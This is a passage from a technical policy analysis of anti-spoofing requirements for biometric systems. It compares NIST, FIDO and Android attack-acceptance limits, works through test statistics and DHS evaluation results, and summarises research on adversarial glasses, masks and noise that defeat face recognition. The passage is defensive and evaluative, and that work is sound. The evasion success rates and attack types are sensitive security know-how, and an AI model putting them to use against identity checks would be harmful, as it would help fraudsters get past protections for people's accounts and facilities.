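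This wording covers evasion better than an accuracy requirement does, because a thief with a mask is an unauthorised party. But it doesn't set a numerical threshold either, and a bank could be tempted to satisfy it by quoting a false match rate. The second factor may not make up for a weak reader, since a thief who has stolen the customer's phone often already has that factor.

The payment rule does not cover the selfie check used to open a new account. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding call for liveness detection in that check, but guidelines are less binding than a regulation. The Reserve Bank of India has a more direct rule. Banks that identify customers by video must use software with face liveness or spoof detection and accurate face matching, and they remain responsible for the result. The rule does not set a minimum performance level for the detector.

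China's *Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, in force since June 2025, cover verification as well as identification. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose, and it must offer a reasonable alternative to people who refuse. Systems must have protections such as encryption, access control and intrusion detection. The Measures set no limit on how many fakes a system may accept, so they do not guarantee that a face check will stop someone wearing a mask. They do reduce the harm when a system wrongly rejects someone, because that person can be verified another way.

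### Whether vague wording is a fault

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) criticise Article 15 for leaving important terms and measurements open. The Act does not define "robustness", "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but in Article 15 it concerns errors and faults, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A contract that requires only "robustness as defined in the AI Act" may therefore leave out deliberate evasion.

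The wording on attacks is also weaker. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues think this may be deliberate, since a provider has more control over its own faults than over attackers.

Their most practical criticism is that accuracy has no fixed metric, so a provider can choose one that makes its product look good. If a provider tests a face check with 980 genuine attempts and 20 fakes, and the system accepts all 1,000, its accuracy is 98% even though it stopped no attacks.

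Nolte and colleagues also read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by a combined result for the system. For biometrics, calculating that result from the component results can mislead. If a detector for fakes lets through 10% of masks and the matcher, tested separately, accepts 50% of masks, multiplying the rates gives 5%. But the most lifelike masks may pass both checks, so the true figure could be as high as 10%. The tester has to attack the complete system to measure it.

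There is still a good case for flexible wording. No defence stops every attack, so a law requiring complete protection would be impossible to meet, as Nolte and colleagues accept. They point out that the Act ties the required level to a system's purpose and the state of the art, and allows some remaining risk if it is acceptable. A number fixed in legislation could also go out of date quickly. The FIDO Alliance can update its own test rules as attacks get easier, while a change to the AI Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Flexible wording also helps enforcement in one respect, because a regulator can act against a system that a simple new trick defeats, even if the system passed last year's test.

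Article 15's flexibility becomes a problem when no standard fills in the detail. EU product law normally leaves numbers and test methods to technical standards, and the Commission originally wanted the AI Act's standards by 30 April 2025. Without them, a regulator could probably prove that a system breaks the law if it accepts any printed photo, but would struggle if it accepts 15% of well-made masks. The remedy is to finish the standards and keep them current, rather than write a percentage into Article 15. Until then, a buyer who needs a limit on accepted fakes has to put it in the contract.

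## Choosing the thresholds and conditions to require

An operator writing a contract that limits how many fakes a system may accept can start from published numbers. NIST sets limits for online enrolment and sign-in to US government services, the FIDO Alliance sets them for products seeking its certification, and Google sets them for Android phones. An operator outside those settings can copy the requirements but has to check what each one leaves out.

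In these documents, "shall" or "must" marks a condition that a compliant system has to meet, and "should" marks a recommendation that an organisation may ignore if it has a good reason. A vendor can ignore every "should" and still truthfully claim to comply. Android's compatibility rules for Android 17 and the FIDO requirements take these meanings from the same internet standard.

### What NIST, FIDO and Google ask for

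| Setting | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, signing in | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group; fake detection for faces; a physical authenticator as well as the biometric; a non-biometric alternative; no voice comparison | Fake detection for fingerprints and irises; attack acceptance under 7%; false non-match rate under 5% |
| NIST, remote enrolment | Attack acceptance under 7%; false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and false non-match rate of 1 in 100, or better; regular independent tests; controls against injected and forged media | Authentication of the camera or device; a search for traces of known AI tools; human review of automated decisions |
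| FIDO, authenticators | Attack acceptance of at most 15% (BioLevel 1) or 7% (BioLevel 2) for each species | No stricter rate |
| FIDO, remote face checks | At most 7% for each species and under 4% overall; no more than five tries; a written account of injection protections | No stricter rate |
| Android, Class 3 | At most 7% overall, 7% for Level A attacks, 20% for Level B and 40% for any one species; false match rate of 1 in 50,000 | At most 7% for any one species |

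NIST's most protective condition is probably its requirement for a physical authenticator, a device such as a phone or security key that proves who is signing in. An attacker with a perfect copy of someone's face still needs that person's device. Cowie, commenting in 2024 for iProov, which sells remote face checks, objected that a device proves only that somebody is holding it. He argued that a face check with good liveness detection gains nothing from adding one. That would be true if the detector were nearly perfect. But when a detector lets through 7% of fakes, the device matters a great deal, because a fraudster with 1,000 stolen identities would also need 1,000 stolen phones.

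The sign-in rules are much weaker on fingerprints. Temoshok and colleagues only recommend fake detection for them, so a government website can accept a reader that has none. A reader without it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each try after five consecutive failures, and stop after 50. With fake detection that meets NIST's conditions, the limits rise to 10 and 100. Someone holding a stolen phone could use up all 100 tries in about 45 minutes.

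The Biometrics Security iTC, an expert group that publishes tests for fake biometrics, told NIST in 2023 that 50 tries without fake detection "seems very high" and that the limit should depend on the false match rate. NIST kept its limits of 50 tries without fake detection and 100 with it, though agencies may set lower ones. These limits are tolerable against random strangers, who would get in about 1% of the time with 100 tries at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. But if each fake has a 7% chance of passing, an attacker could get in within ten tries 52% of the time. An operator that expects fakes should therefore base its attempt limit on the attack acceptance rate.

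NIST's ban on voice makes no exception for systems with good test results. NIST gives no reason in the clause, but detector error rates above 10% on unfamiliar fakes are enough to justify the ban. It applies only to services that follow NIST's rules, so a private bank can still use voice.

In the volume on enrolment, Temoshok and colleagues make the 7% limit mandatory, probably because a new applicant has no registered device to back up the face check. The applicant does have identity documents, but NIST lets automated document checks accept up to 10% of forgeries. If the two checks fail independently, up to 0.7% of fraudsters with a fake face and a forged document get past both. If the fraudsters who beat one check also tend to beat the other, the figure could be as high as 7%. A provider must also publish at least a summary of its test results, so a buyer can read them before signing.

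FIDO's 4% limit for remote face checks is stricter than the 7% limit at which an authenticator can be certified. A laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of 14 types of fake, or 2,100 in all. An authenticator certified at 7% could accept ten attempts with every type, 140 in total, and pass, while a remote face check can accept no more than 83. Buyers of authenticators should also look for a plus sign after the level. At BioLevels 1+ and 2+, the laboratory itself checks the false match rate of 1 in 10,000, using at least 245 subjects. At BioLevels 1 and 2, it uses 25 subjects and confirms only a rate of 1 in 100, and the vendor's own data support the 1 in 10,000 rate.

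### Limits for injected video

None of these documents sets a maximum acceptance rate for injected video, though NIST comes closest. Its enrolment rules require a provider to look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, such as virtual camera software, and to analyse everything an applicant submits for signs of forgery. The provider must also test its forgery-detection software on known fakes, record how many it misses and give that figure to client organisations that ask. The rules do not cap the miss rate, so a client has to ask for it and decide whether it is acceptable.

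NIST also requires staff who check people by video call to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of the face. Cowie argues that these challenges give a "false sense of security" because live face-swapping tools can follow instructions. He represents a company that competes with video calls, but the Spanish case described earlier gives his argument some support, since it came to light only when the suspect's software failed.

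A contract for remote account opening should require an independent evaluation under the European standard CEN/TS 18099 in addition to a FIDO certificate. According to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*, CEN/TS 18099 is the only established standard for testing injection detection and will be the starting point for an international one. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already requires tests and documented evidence of injection detection. The need for this testing is growing. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, a specialist from the test laboratory Ingenium calls detection of presented fakes "fairly mature" and describes injection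 as the industry's main fear in 2026.

A certificate may also not cover NIST's 2025 injection rules. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes how the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turned NIST's revision into criteria that assessors can check. Kantara published the enrolment criteria in March 2026. Services certified under the previous edition may wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch, so one certified in early 2026 could rely on the old rules until 2029. Buyers should ask which revision a certificate covers.

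### Android's tiers and what an average hides

Google ties a phone's biometric privileges to its test results. *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018) describes Google's original scheme, which had two tiers. Strong biometrics had an attack acceptance rate of at most 7%, and anything above that was weak. A weak biometric could unlock the phone but not approve payments, and the owner had to see a warning before turning it on. Mohan acknowledged that two tiers slightly oversimplified the range of products, and Google has since replaced them with the three classes described earlier. Besides its overall rate, each class has separate limits for Level A attacks, Level B attacks and single species.

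| Class | All species together | Level A species | Level B species | Any one species (recommended limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% (7%) |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% (20%) |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% (30%) |

Classes 2 and 3 also need what the Android Open Source Project calls a secure pipeline. It must prevent someone who has taken over the phone's operating system from reading the biometric data or inserting false data. This design condition covers part of the injection problem, which acceptance rates do not measure.

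The tiered scheme limits what a thief can gain from weak face unlock. It also rewards better sensors, because only a phone that passes the strictest tests can offer payments by face. Operators of other systems can use tiers too. For example, a bank might let a customer see a balance after a weak check but require a stronger one before paying someone new. The drawback is that privileges change abruptly at the threshold. Phones that accept 6.9% and 7.1% of fakes get different privileges, although the difference is hard to measure, while phones that accept 1% and 7% get the same ones.

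An overall average can hide a fake that often works. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 species of fake on a phone, 100 times each. The phone accepts two kinds of mask, both Level B, 40 times each, and accepts the other twelve species only 18 times in total. That makes 98 acceptances in 1,400 tries, or exactly 7%. The Level A and Level B averages are also within their limits, so the phone qualifies for Class 3. A thief who knows which masks work will use one. The chance that at least one of five tries succeeds would range from 40% if the same owners are always vulnerable to 92% if each try is independent.

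The average also depends on which fakes the laboratory includes. If it added six kinds of photo that the phone always rejects, the phone's average would fall to 4.9% without any improvement in security. A contract should therefore set the limit for each species separately, as FIDO does. NIST's 7% limit should also apply to each species, since the standard measure NIST uses covers one species at a time.

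### Where the 7% came from

Google chose 7% because most fingerprint readers of the time accepted about that share of fakes. Mohan called it an appropriate starting point for other kinds of biometric and wrote that the threshold could come down as sensors improved. The threshold was therefore based on what products could do in 2018 rather than on the harm a successful fake would cause. Eight years later, it is still the limit for Android's top biometric class.

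FIDO reached the same number in stages. According to the FIDO Alliance's revision history, a 2018 draft allowed up to 20% for most species and up to 50% for the rest. The 2020 edition lowered the limit to 7%, and in 2021 FIDO added a lower certification level at 15%.

NIST's 2017 edition recommended stopping at least 90% of attacks of each type, allowing at most 10% to succeed. The second draft of the new edition, in 2024, raised that limit to 15% in both volumes, and the final text of 2025 lowered it to 7%. The three organisations probably adopted 7% partly because the others used it. A shared limit makes products easier to compare, but it does not show that 7% is safe for a given door or account.

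### Whether 7% is too lax

Critics have attacked Google's limit since at least 2023, and many of them sell competing products. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that Frances Zelazny, who runs the biometrics company Anonybit, called the limit "very very high". Jay Meier of FaceTec, which sells face checks with liveness detection, called it "laughably bad". The article suggests that a strong system should accept closer to 1% of fakes. That figure measures the fake detector alone, whereas Google counts only fakes that get past both the detector and the matcher. Google's limit is even looser than the comparison suggests, because the matcher stops some fakes that fool the detector.

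Meier's larger worry was passkeys, sign-in keys that a device stores and releases after a successful face or fingerprint check. A company that replaces its employees' passwords with passkeys relies on whatever fake detection their phones have. Google replied that phone makers choose which class to build and that it strongly recommends telling users the class and its risk. According to the article, this did not explain why the top class allows 7%.

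FaceTec's comments on the 2024 draft, *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*, called the proposed 15% limit "effectively meaningless". Attackers who find a fake that works will keep using it, so the acceptance rate in the field will rise above the laboratory figure. FaceTec wanted the limit set at zero. As evidence of what is possible, it cited a bounty programme that offers up to $600,000 for beating its software, which it says has withstood more than 150,000 attacks. The company chose what to count, and the total does not show how many attempts were skilled.

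FaceTec is right that attackers will concentrate on what works, but a lower average acceptance rate can still hide a fake that always succeeds. Separate limits for each species of fake and each individual fake would expose it. A limit of zero is also impossible to verify. A system that accepts none of 150 fakes could still have a true acceptance rate of 2%, so whether it meets a zero limit depends partly on chance and on the size of the test.

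The first argument for the 7% limit is feasibility, since a 1% limit would have excluded most fingerprint readers on the market in 2018. Kantara also argued, in comments to NIST, that liveness checks add "significant friction" to enrolment and should be required only at the highest level of assurance. NIST required them for all remote biometric enrolment anyway. The feasibility argument is weaker now, because ordinary phone cameras can reach Class 3 and at least one test laboratory regards the detection of presented fakes as mature.

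A better defence of the 7% limit is that test results are noisy. The FIDO Alliance explains that vendors aim well below the limit because a product that only just meets it could fail by bad luck. Suppose a product has the same true acceptance rate for all 14 species and the tries are independent. With a true rate of 7%, it has almost no chance of passing on every species. To pass nine times in ten, it needs a true rate of about 3%. If FIDO cut the limit to 1% and kept the same test, the product would need a true rate of about 0.1% to have the same chance of passing. A 1% limit would therefore be a much larger change than it appears, and would fail many products whose true rate is below 1%.

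Small tests can also be wrong in the other direction. Google recommends a test with a margin of error of five percentage points, so a phone that scores 7% may have a true rate from 2% to 12%. A buyer who wants to be confident that the true rate is no more than 1% needs a larger test as well as a lower threshold.

A thief who tries to fool a phone needs the phone, gets only a few tries and then faces a PIN. These other safeguards make 7% a reasonable minimum standard for phones, except when a particular person is likely to target the owner. They don't apply to remote account opening, where a fraudster can start again under another name, and they offer little reassurance where one intrusion could kill people. For those uses 7% is too lax, and the critics' 1% is a better target if the test is large enough to support it.

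Lowering the threshold would still leave a weakness in the test itself. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) told NIST that fixed tests fail to find the vulnerabilities of the best products. He wanted security evaluations, in which experts search each product for weaknesses. NIST's final sign-in rules recommend such evaluations but do not require them. Buyers who fear a capable attacker should require them.

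Cowie writes that the best face algorithms change three or four times a week, while a laboratory test takes about 30 days and needs a stable version. Requiring every update to pass an outside test first would therefore delay updates that stop new attacks. He proposes that the vendor test each update itself and that an outside laboratory test any material changes. NIST requires outside tests at intervals and recommends internal tests that follow the update schedule. This is a sensible compromise if the contract sets a date for the next outside test.

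### A model requirement for a control-room door

None of the published standards fits a fingerprint reader on the door to a chemical plant's control room. NIST's sign-in rules exclude entry to buildings, FIDO's laboratories do not test expert attacks, and Google's rules cover Android devices. The clauses below borrow from all three and assume a contract that begins in January 2027.

| Term | Requirement |
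|---|---|
| Scope | The laboratory tests the reader, its software and its link to the lock together, as installed |
| Attacker | An expert with two months, specialised equipment, a good copy of an employee's fingerprint and an identical reader to practise on |
| Species | Fourteen from FIDO's Levels A and B, plus at least two that the testers devise against this reader |
| Threshold | For each FIDO species, the reader accepts at most 3 of 300 tries and never accepts the same fake twice. For each species the testers devise, it accepts at most 2 of 100 |
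| Confidence level | 95% that the true rate is below 3% for each FIDO species and below 7% for each species the testers devise |
| Ordinary errors | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. Authorised staff get in within three tries on at least 199 of 200 occasions |
| Second barrier | A staff card with a protected key, which the system checks before the finger |
| Attempt limit | Three failed tries, including interrupted ones, block the card and alert a guard |
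| Fallback | A guard checks the person face to face, confirms with the shift supervisor and opens the door within a minute. The door always opens from the inside |
| Retest date | By 31 January 2028, and within 60 days of any change to the sensor, matcher or fake detector or any published attack on the reader |

Three acceptances in 300 tries is a measured rate of 1%, the threshold that critics of the current standards want. The laboratory can get 300 tries for each species (type of fake) from 15 volunteers by copying four of each person's fingers and trying every copy five times. FIDO's rules allow it to count up to four fingers of one person as separate subjects. At 30 seconds a try, testing all 14 FIDO species takes about 35 hours. Most of the cost is in making the 840 fakes, and the vendor could spread that cost over several customers.

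The confidence figures assume that the tries are independent. Repeated tries with one fake are not fully independent, so a reader also fails if it accepts the same fake twice. Fakes of the plant's own staff would give a more direct test, but the laboratory would then hold objects that might open the door, so it is safer to use fakes of volunteers.

A reader with a true rate of 0.2% for every FIDO species would pass that part of the test about 95% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would almost always fail. The plant should therefore ask vendors for their existing results before committing to these numbers. The refusal limit should stay in the contract even if the threshold changes, since a vendor could otherwise meet any threshold by making the reader reject more staff.

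The card lets the reader compare a person with one record instead of searching the whole staff list. An intruder with a working fake must also steal a card without its owner reporting the loss. An expert whose fakes pass just under 7% of the time would have at most about a 20% chance in three tries. If, as guessed earlier, there is one attempt every 50 years and other barriers stop nine attackers in ten, that is one intrusion in about 2,500 years, compared with one in 500 years for a fake that always works.

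The guard is the weakest part of this arrangement, because an intruder may find it easier to deceive a person than to copy a finger. The face-to-face check and the call to the supervisor reduce that risk, and the plant should log every use of the fallback and review the log monthly. If no reader can pass the test, the plant should use only the card and the guard rather than loosen the limit. With a looser limit, the reader would still wrongly refuse staff but would not provide the protection that justified those refusals.

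## Testing whether a system meets the requirement

A limit of 3 accepted fakes in 300 tries means little unless the fakes are good. A laboratory could keep almost any reader under that limit by making blurred copies or leaving out the types of fake that work. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, specifies what laboratories should count and report. It sets no pass mark, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a test under the standard even if its product did badly. FIDO and Google set the pass marks and many of the practical rules.

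The standard uses several error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one type that the fake detector, working alone, classifies as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people that the detector wrongly classifies as fakes. FIDO and Google instead limit the attack acceptance rate, which covers the detector and the matcher together.

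### A test with fakes, step by step

Under FIDO Alliance rules, the vendor gives an accredited laboratory a complete working system and normally pays for the test. The vendor chooses the matching threshold, which must stay the same for tests with fakes and tests with honest users. Otherwise a vendor could use a strict threshold to stop the fakes and a lenient one to avoid rejecting honest users.

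The laboratory then chooses the species, or types of fake, to test. Four of FIDO's eight Level B species must suit the product's own technology, because a fake that fools an ordinary camera may not fool an infrared one. Some of the eight can be very similar, since FIDO counts photos from two models of printer as two species. FIDO's secretariat reviews the laboratory's choice, but a buyer should still read the list.

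Next, the volunteers enrol, and the laboratory obtains a copy of each person's face, finger or voice. FIDO's test uses 15 volunteers and 14 types of fake, so the laboratory needs 210 fakes. Google asks for at least ten people.

The laboratory must also show that its fakes are good enough for a valid test, because the matcher will reject a bad likeness whether or not the detector catches it. The Android Open Source Project treats a type of fake as invalid if it could not pass with fake detection switched off. FIDO's laboratories can check a fake on another reader that has no fake detection. Suppose a laboratory tries 15 masks ten times each, and five of them look nothing like their targets. If the system rejects those five every time and accepts 9 of the 100 tries with the other ten, the measured rate is 9 in 150, or 6%. The rate for the usable masks is 9%, which would fail a 7% limit.

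For each species, Google then requires testers to vary the angle and other conditions, find the presentation that unlocks the phone most reliably, and use it for the whole test. Suppose a phone accepts a mask 30% of the time at one angle and never at nine others. A tester who spreads the tries evenly over all ten angles will measure 3%, but an attacker who finds the right angle will succeed 30% of the time. FIDO asks only for natural variation between tries, so its 7% limit and Google's apply to slightly different measurements.

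Each volunteer's fake then gets at least ten tries, and the laboratory computes

attack acceptance rate = accepted tries ÷ (people × tries per person) × 100%

Even this simple calculation depends on which attempts are counted. Sometimes a system doesn't respond to a fake because it finds no face or finger to compare. FIDO counts that as a failed attack, whereas Google leaves it out of the total. If a laboratory makes 150 attempts, gets no response to 50 and has 8 fakes accepted, the rate is 5.3% under FIDO's rule and 8% under Google's, so the same product would pass one test and fail the other.

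FIDO also counts transactions, which may include several attempts before the system decides. A fake that passes 3% of single attempts would pass 8.7% of transactions that allow three independent attempts. Comparing rates from two laboratories therefore requires knowing what each counted as one trial.

### How much a small test can show

A measured rate is an estimate. If the tries are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

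1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of tries. For 7 acceptances in 100 tries, this gives 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, the margin that Google recommends. An exact calculation, which suits small numbers better, puts the true rate between about 3% and 14%.

Tries with the same fake are not fully independent, so ten tries with one mask carry less information than single tries with ten masks. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of tries:

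effective tries = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tries per fake, and r measures how alike the results of those tries are. At r = 0, one result doesn't help predict the next, and at r = 1, every try with a given fake has the same result. The table applies this to 100 tries by ten people.

| r | Effective tries | Margin around a measured 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 53 | 7 points |
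| 0.3 | 27 | about 10 points |
| 1 | 10 | about 16 points |

Extra tries with the same people barely help. A table published by Google lists 385 tries per person for a five-point margin, which takes ten people about 32 hours at 30 seconds a try. That number is right for measuring each person's own rate in the worst case, where it is near 50%. But if tries by the same person are correlated at r = 0.3, those 3,850 tries give only as much information as 33 independent ones. Ten tries per person, 100 in total, take 50 minutes and give as much information as 27. A laboratory learns much more by recruiting more volunteers and making more fakes.

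A result of zero is also uncertain. A system with a true rate of p accepts none of 150 independent tries with probability (1 − p)^150, which is 5% when p is 1.98%. The upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 2%. If each volunteer's fake either always works or never does, the laboratory has in effect tested only 15 cases, and the upper limit rises to 18%.

The number of tries sets a floor on what anyone can claim, as the next table shows for a system that accepts nothing.

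| Claim, with 95% confidence | Independent tries needed, none accepted |
|---|---|
| True rate below 7% | 42 |
| True rate below 3% | 99 |
| True rate below 1% | 299 |
| True rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

FIDO's 150 tries per species are therefore enough to test a 7% limit but too few to test a 1% limit. The pass rule for fakes is also more lenient than the rule for false matches. A product passes on false matches only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval is below the limit. For fakes, FIDO just counts acceptances, and a product passes with 10 in 150, even though its true rate could be as high as about 12%. Under the false-match rule, it could have only about 7 acceptances per species.

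### Tests with injected video

For a long time, biometric testing left out injected media. The international standards for evaluating biometric security focus on the sensor. As the FIDO Alliance explains, they leave the protection of data behind the sensor to general computer-security evaluation. FIDO excludes injection from its own tests of fakes, but says future versions may have laboratories try to break in.

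CEN/TS 18099, the European specification, fills part of this gap. It distinguishes the injection method, which is how the attacker gets data past the camera, from the injection instrument, which is the false image or video. A product can fail on either. It might block the usual ways of replacing a camera feed but accept any deepfake that arrives by another route, or it might recognise deepfakes but accept a stolen recording of the real customer. The laboratory also tests the product with honest users, so that it cannot pass by refusing everyone. The specification has two levels of evaluation, substantial and high.

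A printed photo may work on only one try in ten because the light changes, so testers need many attempts to measure how often it succeeds. Replacing the camera feed needs fewer attempts because a given method usually works every time or not at all, until the vendor changes its software. Repeating a failed method 150 times teaches the laboratory almost nothing, and its time is better spent looking for another. The value of a pass depends on how skilled the testers were and how many days they had, so a buyer should ask about both. The buyer should also ask which platforms they attacked, because a pass for a phone app does not cover the same vendor's web page, where an attacker has more control over the software.

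A forgery detector misses some share of the videos that each deepfake tool produces. A laboratory can estimate that share with ordinary statistics, but only by testing the detector on many videos from many tools.

iProov's face check passed an evaluation by the laboratory Ingenium in 2025. Vendors generally commission these evaluations, so buyers hear mainly about the passes. CEN/TS 18099 also does not cover presentation attacks or the quality of cryptographic protections such as secure chips, so a remote check needs separate evidence on both. ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on CEN/TS 18099, is still in development.

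### Government tests of remote identity checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commissions tests of remote identity checks at the Maryland Test Facility. Government testing makes products easier to compare because one laboratory tests them all, and vendors cannot choose a more lenient one.

An earlier round showed how much products differ. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four fake detectors stopped every attack. Two were active, requiring the user to do something such as turn their head, and two were passive, using only image analysis. Another product had an error rate of 88% on printed photos and screens, against a median of 2%. Results also varied significantly with the model of smartphone, which is a problem for any service that lets customers use their own phones.

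DHS released those results without naming the vendors. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one vendor then identified itself as the maker of a passive system that had caught every attack. The vendor with the 88% error rate had no reason to come forward, and a buyer could have signed a contract with it without knowing about that result.

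The next series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, began in 2025. Its first phase used 1,632 volunteers to test how well 16 systems matched selfies to identity documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds, and five met the stricter goals (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). Later tests in the series covered fake detection, which was far worse than matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

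The vendors' announcements are hard to reconcile. Paravision (2026) says it had the only passive system to meet every threshold, which would mean the other 11 each missed at least one. It also claims to have beaten the best active system on security. But Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives Identy.io's active system an attack error rate (APCER) of 0%, which no system could beat. Part of the explanation may be that the two groups took different tests. According to Identy.io's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), passive systems judged images captured beforehand, while active ones dealt with live users. The trade-press account of the results ranks a third company, Idemia Public Security, first among the active systems, presumably because the ranking covered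 more than attack errors.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when many products are tested. If 18 systems each had a true rate of 1% for accepting attacks, and each faced 150 independent attempts, about four would get a perfect score by luck. A buyer choosing between the top scorers should ask for results for each type of fake and the number of attempts, and should expect the best scorer to do slightly worse in the next test.

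DHS is extending the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Until those results appear, a good score in the rally is evidence only about fakes that someone holds up to a camera.

### Tests with crafted inputs

Neither FIDO's tests nor Google's cover inputs optimised against the recognition model, so methods for testing with such inputs come mostly from research. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework that still describes the main choices a tester has to make: what the attacker may change, how much the attacker knows, whether the aim is impersonation or avoidance, and whether each attack pattern has to work for one photograph or for many.

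The team applied this to five face models. The table gives avoidance results for the largest version of ArcFace, which resisted attack best in most settings. Each figure is the share of 100 test photographs on which the attack worked.

| What the attacker changes | Attacker knows nothing about the model | Knows its design | Knows its design and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | 81% | 86% | 96% |
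| Patterned glasses | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| Stickers on the cheeks and forehead | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| Coloured grid on a face mask | 26% | 54% | 99% |

Patterned glasses pose a minor threat to this model or almost always defeat it, depending on what the attacker knows. A single success rate is therefore almost useless unless the test report also states what the attacker knew. The team added the glasses, stickers and masks to photographs digitally, so a person wearing the real objects would probably succeed somewhat less often.

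Tong and colleagues also retrained the models with a defence that earlier researchers had built against patterned glasses. Face masks still fooled four of the five retrained models more than 70% of the time. On the fifth, FaceNet, the defence cut the masks' success from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against glasses and stickers. A vendor that has hardened its product against one kind of pattern needs to test it separately against the others.

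Optimising attacks against every new version of a product is slow. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) introduces RobFace, a ready-made set of altered photographs that testers can run on any system like an ordinary accuracy test. It has 26,336 samples covering eight kinds of change: two kinds of pixel noise, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For the glasses set, for example, Zhang and Sun generated about 600,000 altered pairs of photographs and selected the 2,334 whose results best reproduced the scores that several known models had received under a full attack.

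RobFace's scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 with the results of full attacks, including on models that Zhang and Sun had kept out of the selection. It ran about 200 times faster. On one model, the average time for each kind of change fell from nearly three hours to 25 seconds. But a high correlation shows only that RobFace ranks models in the right order. For changes in lighting, its scores were visibly different from those of the full attacks. RobFace is useful to a vendor checking whether an update has weakened its product, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

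A third approach is an open competition. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Youverse, a Portuguese company, organised with university researchers, using some public funding. Entrants trained their models on images altered by ten kinds of attack. The organisers then tested the models on a hidden set of 44,000 avoidance attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks, made with four methods, three of them new to the entrants.

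One track was for software that detects altered images. The winner missed 0.19% of them and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the unaltered ones, while the last-place entry missed every altered image and flagged nothing. The winner's error rates are good, but they would cause trouble in a service where altered images are rare. Among a million applications with 100 altered images, it would catch nearly all 100 but flag about 35,000 honest people, so roughly 1 alarm in 350 would be real.

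The other track asked for face matchers that keep working under attack, and the results were much worse.

| Aim | Change to the image | Attacks that beat the winning matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Visibly corrupted pixel values | 82% |
| Avoidance | A grid of black lines | 71% |
| Avoidance | Noise in small patches | 41% |
| Avoidance | Noise designed to carry over between models | 14% |
| Impersonation | Noise in small patches | 20% |
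| Impersonation | Noise designed to carry over between models | 6% |

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that avoidance is easier than impersonation, which fits the idea that preventing a match takes less precision than producing a particular one. The two highest figures probably overstate the danger to a well-designed service, because an image-quality check could reject a face covered in black lines. The matchers were also weak even on clean images, where the winner's equal error rate was 4.1%, far above that of good commercial software.

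### Why a fixed test flatters a system

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs the attack around it, and testing with a prepared set of images does not reproduce this. The winning matcher in the 2025 challenge blurs every image before comparing it, which removes much of the fine noise. The organisers had built their noise on a different model that did not blur images. An attacker who knew about the blur could optimise a pattern to survive it. The challenge did not test for this, so the 6% in the last row is evidence about attackers who know nothing of the defence. Researchers have often broken defences by adapting to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports breaking seven of nine this way.

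A vendor can also train a system to pass a specific test. Zhang and Sun retrained one model on the public version of RobFace, and its score for resisting glasses rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. On a fresh selection of images, drawn with a different random seed, the score fell to 0.52. Nearly half of the apparent robustness came from learning the particular images. The rest seems to be a real improvement, since training on altered images is a recognised defence. But the fresh images were also prepared in advance, and glasses optimised against the retrained model might have lowered the score further.

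Tests with physical fakes have a milder version of this problem. FIDO's laboratories have to give the vendor the recipes and materials for the chosen species of fake well before the test. This helps the vendor prepare and avoids disputes, but it also lets the vendor tune its detector to those exact materials, and criminals don't give such notice.

A contract can reduce the problem by reserving part of the test for unannounced attacks. The laboratory should make some attack artefacts of types the vendor has not seen, and should draw any crafted images from a new selection. It should also have a fixed number of days to attack the actual product, knowing how its defences work. Its report should state how many queries the testers made, because a system that resisted 100 queries may not resist 100,000.

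### What certificates leave out

A certificate covers one version of a product under stated conditions. The tests that FIDO and Google require do not cover several threats, so even a product that passes them by a wide margin may not have been tested against those threats.

| Left out | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
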